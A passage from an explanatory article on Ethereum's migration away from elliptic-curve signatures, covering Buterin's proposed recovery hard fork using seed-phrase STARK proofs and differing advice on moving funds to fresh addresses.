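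Eli Ben-Sasson, the chief executive of StarkWare, thinks 2029 is "too late". He helped invent STARKs, a type of proof that relies on hash functions instead of elliptic curves. StarkWare sells products based on STARKs, so it would benefit from a faster switch. He is right if a break comes before 2029, but nobody has shown that it will, and an earlier deadline would not by itself make the code ready.

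a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* makes the opposite case. It argues that people often exaggerate how soon a quantum computer will arrive, and that calls for an immediate, wholesale switch overlook the costs and risks of moving too early. It makes an exception for encryption, which it wants replaced immediately. a16z crypto belongs to a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, some of which would have to pay for a migration.

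The argument about quantum computers doesn't answer the concern about AI, but the point about moving too early applies to both threats. The two criticisms are easier to reconcile if the migration can happen in stages. Developers could give account owners an optional hash-based signature as soon as it is ready, and take longer to change how validators sign their votes, where a mistake would affect everyone. This would match the post-quantum team's ranking of user accounts ahead of validator keys.

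### If a break comes first

In March 2024, Buterin published a plan on Ethereum's research forum for a hard fork to rescue users' funds if someone suddenly started stealing them with a quantum computer. The plan would work much the same way after a mathematical break, because it relies on hash functions.

Most wallets don't choose a private key directly. They start from a seed phrase, usually 12 or 24 words, and put it through a series of hash calculations to produce the key. In simplified form:

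seed phrase → private key k → public key P → address

Someone who can compute discrete logarithms can recover k from P. They still can't recover the seed phrase from k, because that would mean reversing a hash function. Knowing the seed phrase would therefore distinguish the owner from a thief who also knew k.

Buterin proposed that developers respond to an emergency as follows:

1. Undo all blocks from the point at which large-scale theft became obvious.
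2. Stop accepting ordinary transactions signed with ECDSA.
3. Let owners submit a STARK showing that they know the secret from which their private key came, without revealing that secret.
4. Attach new rules to the account, so that the owner can use a quantum-resistant signature from then on.

An owner with a seed phrase could recover the account at the same address. Owners could not produce the required proof if their software had picked k at random, without hashing anything first, or if they had saved the private key but lost the seed phrase. Many companies that store cryptocurrency for clients use systems in which several computers create a key together, so no single seed ever exists. These companies hold some of the largest balances and might need a separate rescue.

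Reversing blocks wouldn't reverse their effects outside the blockchain. Suppose a thief steals 1,000 ETH and sells it to an exchange, which sends dollars to the thief's bank. Reversing the blocks would return the ether to its owner but leave the exchange without the ether or the dollars. Honest people who had sold something for ether during those hours would also lose both the ether and what they sold. A careful thief might also rob a few accounts at a time, leaving no obvious point to return to. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* lists this kind of ambiguity among the drawbacks of a rescue, and the split after The DAO suggests that some users would reject a rescue.

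The plan covers users' accounts. It doesn't provide new keys for validators, replace KZG or repair rollups that rely on elliptic curves. If attackers could forge most validators' votes, developers would need a new way to run the chain before anyone could reclaim an account, which is one reason the stopgap planned for J* matters. Buterin wrote that developers could start building the rescue tools straight away. Having them ready and tested would be useful even if the migration stays on schedule, because millions of people would otherwise have to use unfamiliar software during a crisis.

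### What holders can do now

Drake aimed his advice to move assets to fresh addresses mainly at large holders. EconoTimes reports that he suggested it for custodians and for people with more than about $10 million or 50 BTC. According to *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* (Wise, 2026), he wanted the largest custodians, including Binance and Robinhood, to go first.

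As Wise points out, Bitcoin's creator recommended a new key for each transaction as early as 2008, to protect privacy. The practice suits Bitcoin better than Ethereum, where people use one account for tokens, loans and applications. Emptying an Ethereum account that holds ether and ten kinds of token may take eleven separate transfers, and the first would reveal the account's public key while the other assets were still there. Drake therefore recommends that anyone who spends from such an address move everything else to another fresh one, ideally in the same block. Signing in to an application with an account can also reveal its public key, even without a transaction.

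Drake also said that leaving "bunker mode" safely will require post-AI cryptography, which Ethereum's ordinary accounts don't yet have. Until then, the assets are safest if they aren't moved, but an exchange that pays out withdrawals every hour has to move them.

Buterin was more cautious, writing on 7 October that he didn't recommend that anyone "scramble to move their funds to new wallets today", though he did want people to take the risk from AI seriously. That is sensible advice for most people, because someone moving savings in a hurry can copy the wrong address, lose a new seed phrase or fall for a fake wallet, and those losses already happen. A custodian with billions of dollars behind one exposed key has more reason to move soon, since it would be an obvious early target and can rehearse the move. Owners should keep their seed phrases whether or not they move their funds, because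 a recovery fork of the kind Buterin proposed may be impossible to use without one.
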